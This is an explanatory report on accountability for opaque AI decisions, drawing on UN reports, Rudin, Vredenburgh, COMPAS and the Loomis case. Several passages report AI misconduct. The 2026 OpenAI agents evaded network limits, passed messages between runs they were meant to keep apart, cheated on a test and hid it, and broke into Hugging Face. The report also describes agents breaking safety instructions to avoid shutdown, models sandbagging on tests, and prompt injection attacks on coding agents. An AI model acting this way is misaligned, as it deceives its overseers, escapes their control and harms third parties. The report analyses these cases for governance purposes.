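# Accountability for decisions made by AI systems that no one fully understands

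## What the UN advisory body said, and why trained models are opaque

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a loan, which scan needs a second look, whom to interview and whose benefits to stop. Much of this software learned its behaviour from data, and the people who built it often cannot explain why it produced a particular output. Accountability for these decisions concerns who has to answer when an output hurts someone, and how much it should matter that nobody can explain it.

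In September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote in *Governing AI for Humanity* (executive summary, paragraph viii) that "no one currently understands all of AI's inner workings" well enough to fully control its outputs or predict how it will evolve. It added that nobody holds decision makers accountable for developing, deploying or using systems they do not understand.

The Advisory Body had existed for about eleven months. Its members served in a personal capacity and described their text as a majority consensus that no member had to endorse point by point. Neither sentence has a footnote. Both are steps in an argument for governing AI internationally. The argument is that companies build and sell the technology across borders, and the harm from ill-founded decisions will probably cross borders too, so national rules will not be enough. The two sentences are the considered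 opinion of a broad committee and are worth checking against its reasoning.

When a bank buys a credit-scoring system, the company that trained the model is the developer, and the bank, which uses the system in its own work, is the deployer (some writers say operator). An applicant the bank turns down is an affected person, and so is anyone a system harms, even if they never dealt with its owner. One organisation can be both developer and deployer, and the Advisory Body's "decision makers" work in both kinds of organisation.

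This report uses the definition of accountability in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament or professional body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Liability, the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, is one possible consequence. Under this definition, a bank can escape accountability because it has no explanation to give, because nobody is entitled to ask for one, or because it faces no consequences for a bad one.

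Opacity undermines accountability when someone has to explain a decision. Suppose a regulator asks why a bank refused an applicant, and the bank can reply only that the score fell below the threshold. The bank has then described what it did without justifying it. But people at the bank can explain the earlier decision to let the system score applicants. They know, or ought to know, what tests they ran, what error rate they accepted and who was supposed to monitor the system.

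### A summary stronger than its argument

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI explained the two sentences in paragraphs 33 to 35, in milder terms than the summary. It wrote that leading technical experts acknowledge that many AI models remain opaque and that nobody can fully predict or control their outputs, even though these may harm people elsewhere. It argued that growing reliance on opaque algorithms, for decisions and for content, can undermine fair treatment and safety. It accepted that humans "often remain legally accountable" for decisions to automate processes that affect others, but worried that enforcement mechanisms may not develop fast enough to give this accountability "prompt and meaningful effect". It concluded that there is a societal risk that ever fewer people will answer for the harm that follows from their decisions to automate, even as the systems grow more powerful.

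The executive summary changes "many" models to AI in general. It also changes a legal duty that often exists, but may work too slowly, to no accountability at all. Paragraph 42 of the main text repeats both sentences almost word for word, so a hasty edit of the summary is an unlikely explanation. The document contains a strong version and a weak version of the same claim, a few pages apart.

The weak version is much easier to defend. In discussing biased AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a separate and later UN body, pointed out that discrimination is illegal in most jurisdictions. A bank that discriminates is not obviously exempt from the law because it used a model to do so. The applicant may still be unable to prove the discrimination, which is the difficulty paragraph 34 describes.

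The strong version survives if the second sentence of paragraph viii is read as concerning accountability for developing, deploying or using a system *one does not understand*. Paragraphs 34 and 35 concern accountability for harm and for the decision to automate, which is different. A bank can owe compensation for an unlawful refusal without ever being asked whether anyone on its staff understood the model when the bank bought it. Paragraph v of the same summary supports this reading, since the Advisory Body complained there that accountability is often absent for deploying "non-explainable AI systems that impact others". On this reading, the complaint is that no one faces consequences for ignorance itself until something goes wrong, and perhaps not then. This claim is more interesting than the literal one, but it needs an argument, which the Advisory Body did not supply, for why deployers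 ought to understand what they use when people have always used things they did not understand.

### How training produces a model that nobody wrote

A programmer writing a traditional lending program might include a rule that refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income. When the program refuses someone, an investigator can find the line of code responsible and ask the person who wrote it to justify the rule, though the justification may be poor.

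A developer who trains a model writes no such line. The engineers set up a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has billions of them. The engineers then feed in examples. For a credit model, these might be past loans, each with a record of whether the borrower repaid. For a language model, they are mostly text, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the exercise as predicting the next token or filling in a missing piece. Tokens are units of text, usually a little smaller than words.

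Suppose the text runs "the capital of France is Paris", and a half-trained model gives "Paris" a probability *p* of 0.02. The training software computes a penalty, *L* = −ln *p*, which here comes to about 3.9. It then works out, for every weight *w*, how the penalty would change if that weight rose very slightly, and it moves the weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the penalty:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

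*η* sets the size of the step. If many such adjustments bring *p* up to 0.6, the penalty falls to about 0.5. The software repeats this process over an enormous quantity of text. People choose the data, the penalty, the layout of the arithmetic and when to stop, but not the value of any particular weight. A weight has its value only because moving it there lowered the penalty.

According to the Panel, language models learn templates and also transformations, which are ways to turn one sentence into many related ones by changing the subject, tense or style. Most of these transformations keep a sentence fluent, but far fewer keep it true. For example, replacing one person's name with another's in an accurate biography leaves it just as readable but may make it false. A model can therefore state a falsehood confidently even though no engineer put it there, and there is no faulty line of code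 to remove.

Developers then usually add a stage of trial and error, called reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, software or people score the attempts, and training strengthens whatever tended to come before a high score. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains the standard term "reward hacking," which means that a model learns to get the reward in a way its trainers never intended. In the classic example, from about a decade ago, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle around collecting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Anyone watching the screen can see what has gone wrong in a game like this, but it is much harder to notice when the task is long and the people scoring it look only at the final answer.

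The developer has every one of these numbers, and for open-weight models, anyone can download them. Anybody with enough computing power can rerun an output and trace each multiplication that led to it. But that record does not explain the output, just as a complete ledger of every purchase made in a country would not explain why the price of bread had gone up. None of the multiplications corresponds to anything like "too much debt". Each weight contributes to a vast number of different outputs, and each output draws on a vast number of weights.

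With the weights, the bank can change the applicant's income, run the model again and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. Interpretability researchers, who study models' internals, are trying to recover something closer to the reasons for a decision. Training alone doesn't make a model unreadable, since a loan officer can work through a scorecard with eight fitted weights by hand. Large models are hard to understand because of the number of weights and the way they interact, which also account for much of these models' capability.

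"Opaque" therefore covers several situations, which call for different remedies. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which discusses systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, distinguishes three kinds of opacity, and people in the field still use its classification as the standard one. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state deliberately withholds a system's workings. The second is technical illiteracy, where the workings are available but the person looking lacks the skill to read them. The third arises from machine learning itself and from the scale at which it becomes useful. A court order can end secrecy and an expert witness can make up for illiteracy, but neither does much about the third kind, because an expert who gets the weights under a court order finds the ledger described above.

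All of these appear in the evidence that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gathered in 2026. Developers keep information about their systems to themselves, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to follow the changes. Solving both problems would still leave the models themselves opaque.

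Burrell's distinction also clarifies the Advisory Body's two sentences. The first, that "no one" understands AI's inner workings, can only refer to the opacity of the model itself, since secrecy and illiteracy both leave somebody who does understand. The second, about decision makers and systems *they* do not understand, could refer to any of the three kinds of opacity. A hospital manager may not understand a system because the vendor's contract forbids inspection, or because nobody at the hospital can read the documentation. Those managers have a much weaker excuse than they would if no one understood the system, because they could have asked for a different contract or hired someone who could read the documentation.

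### Whether the other failures follow from the first

The Advisory Body's first sentence contains three claims: people do not understand all of AI's inner workings, cannot fully control its outputs, and cannot predict its evolution. It is worded as if the second and third claims followed from the first. They would follow only if control and prediction required understanding, but it is often possible to control or predict a system without understanding it.

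The words "all" and "fully" make the claim true of nearly everything complicated. Nobody understands all the inner workings of a large hospital, for example, or fully controls its outcomes. It is more useful to ask how much control a deployer can have with the understanding it has.

The bank has quite a lot of control over its model, even if no one knows what the weights mean. It can restrict the model to making recommendations, cap the loans it may approve, send borderline scores to a person and switch the model off. These controls limit the outputs but don't make them right, so a model that can only approve or refuse loans can still refuse the wrong people. Organisations have always had this sort of control over staff whose minds they could not read.

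Limits on what a system can do are less reliable when the system can act on those limits. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and act on its own towards a goal with the tools at its disposal. It can browse, run code or operate a computer. The Panel's July 2026 report found that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will not violate their instructions, and that evidence is accumulating of cases where they already do. In laboratory settings, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Outsiders can also take control of agents. By hiding instructions in documents or code that the agents would read, attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. Lack of understanding and lack of control are more closely connected for an agent than for a credit score,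 because a deployer who cannot tell what the agent is pursuing has trouble knowing which limits it will test.

In the claim about prediction, "its evolution" could mean two things. It could mean how a given model will behave as its inputs and circumstances change, which relates to paragraph 33, on outputs that nobody can fully predict. It could also mean the course of the technology as a whole. The Advisory Body used the word in this second sense in paragraph 31, when it referred to the evolution of AI development, deployment and uses.

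Testing a single model predicts a good deal about its behaviour, even when no one can see how it works inside. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, which was sensible because they had seen its effects on a great many patients. Similarly, a bank that has checked a model against ten thousand past applicants has a fair idea of its error rate on the next thousand, provided they resemble the earlier ones. It knows much less about how the model will perform on unusual applicants or in a recession next year. The aspirin comparison is weaker for the newest systems, because a drug does not behave differently when it is being tested. The Panel reports that AI models may recognise when someone is testing them, and may lower their performance on tests of dangerous capabilities, whether or not they have been instructed to. Where that happens, good test results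 are no longer good evidence, and understanding the model's internals would help most.

Forecasting the technology is a different exercise, and it doesn't require examining a model's weights. In May 2024 the Advisory Body asked 348 AI experts from 68 countries what they expected over the following 18 months. Some 74 per cent expected technical change to speed up, and 89 per cent expected adoption to speed up. Technical change does seem to have accelerated. The Panel's 2026 report reproduces an index of AI capabilities that rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since. Forecasters also get things wrong. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, well before many experts had predicted. But progress depends on money, chips, electricity, data and politics as much as on how networks compute, and someone who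 understood one model perfectly still could not predict next year's investment from it. The claim about prediction may well be true in this sense, but it has little to do with opacity.

Failing to understand a system therefore does not always mean failing to predict or control it. Lack of understanding weakens control over agents and prediction in unfamiliar conditions, but it may weaken neither much for a narrow system in familiar conditions. This matters a lot for accountability, because a deployer who says "nobody understands these models" has addressed why it cannot explain a particular output, but not whether it tested, limited and monitored the system, which it could have done without that understanding.

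### What the Scientific Panel added in 2026

The Advisory Body recommended in 2024 that the UN create a standing scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Panel has 40 members and a mandate to assess evidence without prescribing policy. The page for its *Preliminary Report* quotes Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand". This is too strong as a general rule, as the aspirin example shows, but it is a fair remark about governments that depend on companies for their facts.

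On accountability, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was closer to the Advisory Body's paragraph 34 than to its summary. In section 2.8, on human rights, the Panel found that many of the systems people use to make decisions about individuals and communities lack sufficient transparency and explainability. This makes it harder to hold developers and deployers legally accountable, and it impedes access to justice and effective remedies. The Panel therefore treats missing explanations as an obstacle to an existing legal process. Its finding helps explain how opacity can lead to impunity, which the Advisory Body left vague. Affected people who cannot find out what happened cannot show that anyone did wrong. The Panel did not estimate how often this defeats a claim in practice.

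The other addition concerns agents. Institutions that grew up to oversee static models, with a person checking the output, do not fit systems that act in the world and can cause loss "without an identifiable human in the loop", in the Panel's phrase. The bank has a credit committee that somebody can summon. An agent that hires other agents to finish a job may leave nobody who made, or even saw, the decision that did the damage. The Panel added that human oversight is still not a measurable requirement, with definite expectations about when someone must be able to step in or reverse an action. (Its critics include Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, who charges that the Panel's very definition of AI leaves out the people who build it.)

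Within weeks there was a real case. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had been training and testing models on cybersecurity tasks, including some models never intended for release. Between May and July 2026, agents in this work got round the restrictions on their network access, passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated on the test and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the incident published in September by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says that no human directed the individual steps. The disclosed damage was limited. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, Scientific American reported.

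The most detailed account is the developer's, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). It reports that the test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their improvised message exchange. The agents rarely gave up. Many had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they concluded from public material about the test that the answer alone would not count, so they carried on for days. OpenAI's own version of the grading software checked only the answer, and the intrusion gained the agents no points.

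That would have been hard to predict from a list of weights, or from anything else. OpenAI had the weights, the logs and every reason to find the causes, but its explanation is still tentative. It says that reinforcement of earlier cheating during training "may have contributed", and that the habit of unauthorised communication probably spread from training in which agents were allowed to cooperate. Trained models are opaque in the sense that even the people best placed to understand them can give a plausible history of a behaviour but cannot point to a line of code that caused it.

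The agents did produce written reasoning as they worked. One wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" but would serve the goal. Another wrote that it should do no unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused; a second agent then posted the word GO and a six-minute deadline. Such text may not faithfully report what drives a model, but people could read it, and some of the warning signs reached people early. A team inside OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access and message-passing in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this activity was, and the tests resumed after repairs. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff connected it to the break-in the next day, and on 21 July the company said publicly that its models were involved.

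The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), draws two lessons. The immediate one is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked and safeguards are falling behind capabilities. The graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The brief uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot count on being able to steer an autonomous system, keep it within limits or shut it down. It distinguishes this from ordinary error in a passage that Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length. Greater competence reduces errors caused by lack of knowledge, but it may worsen what researchers call misalignment, in which a system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with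 its user's intentions, because it helps the system reach that goal. The Panel put no probability on a severe loss of control and declined to treat that uncertainty as reassurance.

The incident supports the Advisory Body's first sentence on control, since the agents went where OpenAI had meant them not to go. It is weaker evidence that they got there because nobody understood the models. The brief lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, and engineers can improve all of these without learning anything about the models' weights. OpenAI had also chosen to run the tests with reduced safeguards to see what the models could do. The Panel's more serious lesson is about whether better containment will keep working against more capable agents. One incident cannot settle that, but it is a reason not to be complacent.

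In its 2024 poll, the Advisory Body asked experts about fourteen kinds of harm, and most respondents were concerned or very concerned about twelve of them. The two that fell short of a majority were unintended autonomous actions by AI systems and unintended interactions among several AI systems.

As a case of accountability in Bovens's sense, the aftermath is about half complete. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so no contract between the two could obscure who was to blame, and Hugging Face was an affected party that had agreed to nothing. OpenAI published an explanation and let outside investigators in. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Two of the investigators were there on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the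 third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on contract to METR. OpenAI could redact what they wrote, and they say they flagged the redactions that mattered to their conclusions. They could ask questions and publish a judgement, but they could not make the company act on it. Who must pay for the damage is a question for liability law.

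## The view that opaque systems should not make serious decisions about people

One response to the Advisory Body's complaint is that the bank should never have bought a credit model that nobody can understand. People who take this view want deployers to use systems whose reasoning a person can follow when a decision can take away someone's liberty, income or home. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She uses "black box" to mean a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

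Rudin calls a model interpretable when its designers have restricted its form so that people can understand it, for example to a short list of rules or a one-page scorecard. Many developers instead train a model of any complexity, then build a second, simpler model that imitates the first and use it as a post-hoc explanation.

Rudin argues that such an explanation can't be fully faithful. If it matched everything the original model computes, it would be equivalent to that model, and the bank would not need the original. A rejected applicant cannot tell whether the explanation and the model differ in their own case. If the two agree on 90 per cent of applicants, one explanation in ten accounts for a decision the bank did not make.

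Even if an imitation matched all of a model's outputs, it might reach them differently. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race. An imitation that used race could make nearly the same predictions. Using it to explain a prediction could then mean telling a defendant "you are high risk because you are Black", which is not how the original model reached its answer.

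A defender of post-hoc explanations can reply that an incomplete explanation, such as "Your debts were too high", may be true and useful even if it omits forty smaller influences. Rudin answers that explanations often omit what matters. She shows heat maps of the parts of a dog photograph that an image classifier relied on. The map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so knowing which parts the classifier relied on does not reveal why it chose "Siberian husky". Her objection is to the quality of explanations in practice, and better methods could weaken it.

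Rudin proposes a milder rule than her title suggests. For certain high-stakes decisions, nobody could deploy a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Either rule would allow a black box that clearly outperformed every interpretable model. But Rudin wrote that, after working on many high-stakes problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had yet to find one that needed a black box.

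### A rule list and a secret score

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, treats the formula as a trade secret. The readable competitor is a list of if-then rules that a program called CORELS learned from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the list *f* that minimises

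(share of past defendants *f* gets wrong) + *λ* × (number of rules in *f*)

Here *λ* is the penalty for each extra rule. When it is set to 0.005, a rule is included only if it cuts the error by at least half a percentage point. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, compared rule lists learned with this penalty to COMPAS. It counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend within two years.

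| | Rule list | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| How it predicts | 1. Male and aged 18 to 20: arrest. 2. Otherwise, aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences: arrest. 3. Otherwise, more than three prior offences: arrest. 4. Everyone else: no arrest. | A score from 1 to 10, from a secret formula |
| Inputs | Age, sex, number of prior offences | More than 130 factors |
| Average accuracy on new cases | 66.5% | 66.0% |

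The accuracies are averages over ten splits of the data, and the gap between them is much smaller than the standard deviation across splits, which is almost two percentage points. The extra factors did not measurably improve accuracy. They also give whoever fills in the form more chances to make a mistake. If one entry in a hundred is wrong, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent.

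Neither tool is very accurate, since each was wrong about one defendant in three. Both also had much higher false positive rates for Black defendants than for white ones, so a readable model can still be unfair. But its objectionable rules are visible. The list predicts an arrest for every male defendant aged 18 to 20, whatever his record, and a defence lawyer can tell the judge what is wrong with that.

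COMPAS is opaque because Northpointe keeps its formula secret. Rudin notes that experts designed the formula by hand, and that people could probably read it if the company released it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an elaborate commercial tool can be no better than a few public rules, but poor evidence about what a large neural network can do. Rudin thinks the secrecy persists because it is profitable. Northpointe would find it hard to charge courts for three published rules, and it loses nothing when a mistaken score lengthens someone's sentence.

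Eric Loomis challenged the use of one of these scores in his sentencing. Wisconsin prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The trial court ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. It imposed consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

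Loomis appealed, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes what he could learn about his scores. He could see the scores and his answers to 21 questions, including that he had twelve previous arrests, and he could point out any wrong answers. But he could not find out how much each answer counted or how the program turned the answers into a score, and the trial court didn't know either. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the court could not tell whether the program had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

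The justices nevertheless upheld the sentence. They held that a court may consider a COMPAS score if the score does not determine the outcome and the report carries warnings, including one that the formula is secret. Their serious argument for such tools was that the alternative is often a judge's intuition. The trial court had said it would have passed the same sentence without the score. The developer of COMPAS said he had not designed it for sentencing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

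The rule list would probably not have given Loomis a better prediction, because someone with twelve arrests very likely falls under the third rule. But his lawyer could have pointed out that the prediction came from his record, which the court was already counting against him. With COMPAS, nobody outside Northpointe could establish whether that was true. Northpointe's guide, which the justices cited, describes the scores as based largely on criminal history, but Rudin analyzed the scores and wrote that they do not seem to depend heavily on it. The trial court may have counted his record twice, or it may have counted something else that Loomis never had a chance to dispute.

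### Why people need reasons

Rudin's argument is mostly practical. She thinks readable models are easier to check and usually just as accurate. *The Right to Explanation*, by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, offers a moral argument that would still apply if readable models were less accurate. Vredenburgh begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is executed without learning the charge against him. She compares this to a real case in Washington, D.C., which introduced a proprietary model to rate teachers and fired some of them because of its outputs. The teachers could find no one to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

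Vredenburgh thinks the teachers lost the ability to engage in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means having a say in the rules, getting mistakes corrected, and planning how to meet the rules. A teacher who doesn't know what the model's ratings are based on cannot work towards a better rating or show that the current one is wrong. The loss is most serious when institutions such as courts and welfare offices have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them. Punishment, for example, is legitimate only if people could have avoided it by following the rules.

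People need an explanation of a decision as well as evidence that something went wrong. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs that he was qualified for and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not know from a red score that they had anything to complain about. They need to know what the employer was testing for and why it thought the test was relevant.

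Vredenburgh wants deployers to state the general rules and the reasons for them, tell people what they usually need to do to satisfy the rules, and provide free experts to help. She doesn't ask them to release the model's weights. Knowing the general rules can be enough for people to spot an error. An Australian government algorithm for detecting welfare overpayments assumed that everyone earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Once people with seasonal work knew this, they could see why their debt notices were wrong without being told how the system had handled their own files.

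She is therefore more lenient than Rudin about complex models. She thinks a deployer may use one and explain it with simpler rules that are approximately true. But she makes an exception for high-stakes decisions that impose a harm or concern something people are entitled to, in which she includes credit. For those decisions, she argues, the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that leave people no opportunity to understand how to comply.

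Vredenburgh accepts that a false explanation is useless or harmful to anyone who relies on it. She also allows explanations that use simpler rules to imitate the system, but Rudin expects such imitations to be wrong for some of the people who receive them. Anyone who accepts both points has a reason to adopt a stricter standard than either Vredenburgh or Rudin proposes.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

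This view is much easier to accept if readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, and Rudin has a mathematical reason to expect that they often can. For a given dataset, Rudin defines the Rashomon set as every model whose error is at most *L** + *ε*, where *L** is the error of the most accurate model anyone can find and *ε* is small. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains some simple models.

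Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why noise tends to make the set of about equally good models large. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently because one loses a job, and no model can predict that from the records. In noisy data, complicated models fit chance patterns that do not recur, so they do worse on new cases. Analysts respond by restricting themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of these are about equally good. Photographs contain little noise of this kind, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair, so complicated models do not have the same disadvantage. Rudin accepts that enormous networks dominate work on images and language.

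She also has examples of readable models performing at least as well as opaque ones. In a reply to a 2001 article, a credit-scoring specialist at Fair Isaac reported that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. In 2018 the organisers of a contest on credit data asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well.

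Newer comparisons are less kind to the claim. *TabArena* (2025) is a running benchmark for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns such as loan records. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce its standings for 99 methods on 51 datasets. The most accurate readable method among those below is the Explainable Boosting Machine, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds them up:

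score = constant + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debt) + *f*₃(age) + …

A bank can print each curve and see exactly what an applicant's debts did to the score.

| Method | Readable? | Elo rating | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (many combined decision trees) | No | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | Yes | 1,254 | 20.6% |
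| Random forest (many combined decision trees) | No | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 33.8% |

*TabPFN-3* (2026) explains both measures. Elo comes from head-to-head comparisons, and a method with a 400-point lead should win ten times for every loss. Room for improvement ("improvability") is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over the datasets. The boosting machine beats the random forest, a standard opaque method. It trails LightGBM by 156 points, so LightGBM should do better on about 71 per cent of datasets (1 / (1 + 10^(−156/400))), though usually not by much. It should lose to Kumo-Tabular about 98 per cent of the time, and by a larger margin. If the boosting machine's error on some dataset were 0.20, the best method's would typically be around 0.16.

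Kumo-Tabular belongs to a new class of networks that developers pretrain on many tables, often artificial ones. Such a network takes in past cases from a new dataset and makes predictions without further training. In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex networks had made no progress on many noisy problems, and could not. That claim is now hard to defend for tabular data in general. She could reply that the benchmark mixes noisy datasets with cleaner ones and that most of the gains may come from the cleaner ones. The averages don't show whether they do. A bank would have to run the comparison on its own loans to find out which kind of model predicts better there, and that is a good argument for Rudin's weaker proposal, which would require the bank to run it.

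Researchers are also making the newer networks more readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports a readable version with 82.87 per cent average accuracy on 55 datasets, against 83.33 per cent for the best opaque version. The readable version predicts by taking a weighted average of past outcomes, so a bank could list the earlier borrowers who counted most against an applicant. The bank still could not see why the network treats those borrowers as similar to the applicant. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a readable neural network that beat other readable models on nearly all the datasets its developers tried, and did slightly worse than XGBoost, a popular opaque method, on three.

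A law could not simply name one approved method for building readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen such methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best for classification, which includes deciding whether to approve a loan. The methods that do the most to keep a model short also took significantly longer to train. A deployer who wants a readable model has to try several methods and needs staff who know how to do that.

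For images, Rudin points to networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as the typical head of a species, and adding up the similarities. These networks were roughly as accurate as the ones they were based on. The comparisons are real steps in the computation, though a deep network still determines which parts count as similar.

### What the rule would forbid now

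Language models now screen job applicants and summarise case files. Rudin's main proposal bans a black box that a simple model can match, such as COMPAS. Oddly, it permits a far more opaque language model to screen applicants if no interpretable model can do the same job, and no rule list can read a CV. The stricter view, that no opaque system should make serious decisions about people, would stop a language model from rejecting applicants or cutting off benefits. Vredenburgh's position would probably forbid it to cut off benefits, because people are entitled to them, but might let it screen applicants if the employer explained its criteria in general terms.

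Rudin's proposal also requires a measure of performance. A bank eventually sees which of its borrowers repaid, but an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done, and there is no agreed way to score a summary of a case file. Where nobody can measure performance, a vendor can easily claim that its model outperforms the readable alternative.

A rule about automated decisions might not apply when a caseworker reads a model's summary and then stops someone's benefits, because the caseworker made the decision. But if the summary left out a doctor's letter, that omission may have determined the outcome. To protect what Vredenburgh cares about, a rule would have to cover systems that select what the decision maker sees.

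An employer could satisfy a strict rule by using a language model only to copy facts, such as qualifications and years of experience, from each CV into a table, and then scoring the table with a published scorecard. Applicants could then correct wrong entries and dispute the points, which is more than Loomis could do. The copying would still be opaque, but anyone could check an entry against the CV without knowing how the model found it. However, the scorecard would ignore anything the table has no column for.

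It would be simpler if developers could train language models that people can understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to do this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They then gave the models 20 simple Python tasks and, for each task, removed every part the model didn't need. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than the corresponding part of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

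One of these circuits, with just 12 nodes and nine connections, chooses whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. One node detects the opening mark, another registers its type, and a later component copies the type to the end. Another circuit measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging over all the text so far. The researchers understood this mechanism well enough to predict that a long list would dilute the average and cause an error, which it did. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one by one, far more than in ordinary models.

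Assessing a CV is much more complex than closing a quotation mark, however. Researchers needed about a day to interpret each circuit by hand. Among models of the same size, those with fewer nonzero weights were less capable, and the team struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues call such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. An employer required to use a readable language model today could not buy a suitable one.

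### When the opaque system is more accurate

The main objection to the view is that refusing to use an accurate opaque system also harms people. Suppose that, of every thousand cancers, a readable model misses 60 and an opaque one misses 40. If a hospital insists on the readable model, twenty more patients miss an early diagnosis, and a clear explanation does not make up for that. Doctors made a similar choice when they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

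Rudin's proposal does not cover this case, because it applies only where a readable model does equally well. She also doubts that an advantage measured on a fixed dataset always holds in practice. She cites a network for reading X-rays that had learned to rely on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Such a network can score well in tests and then fail at a hospital with different equipment. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Readable models let the team and the power engineers find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

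This is a good reply where the data are messy and experts have time to examine the model, but it is weaker as a general defence. Rudin grants that a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the X-ray problem, and a hospital could also have found it by testing the network on scans from elsewhere.

Vredenburgh concedes more, agreeing that banning all complex models would sacrifice too much because accurate ones can help distribute benefits and burdens fairly. But she thinks an institution must be justifiable to each person under it, so better results on average do not justify penalizing someone under rules they had no way of knowing. This argument is persuasive for prison sentences and benefits, but much less so for the cancer scan, because the patient is not trying to comply with anyone's rules and mainly wants an accurate diagnosis.

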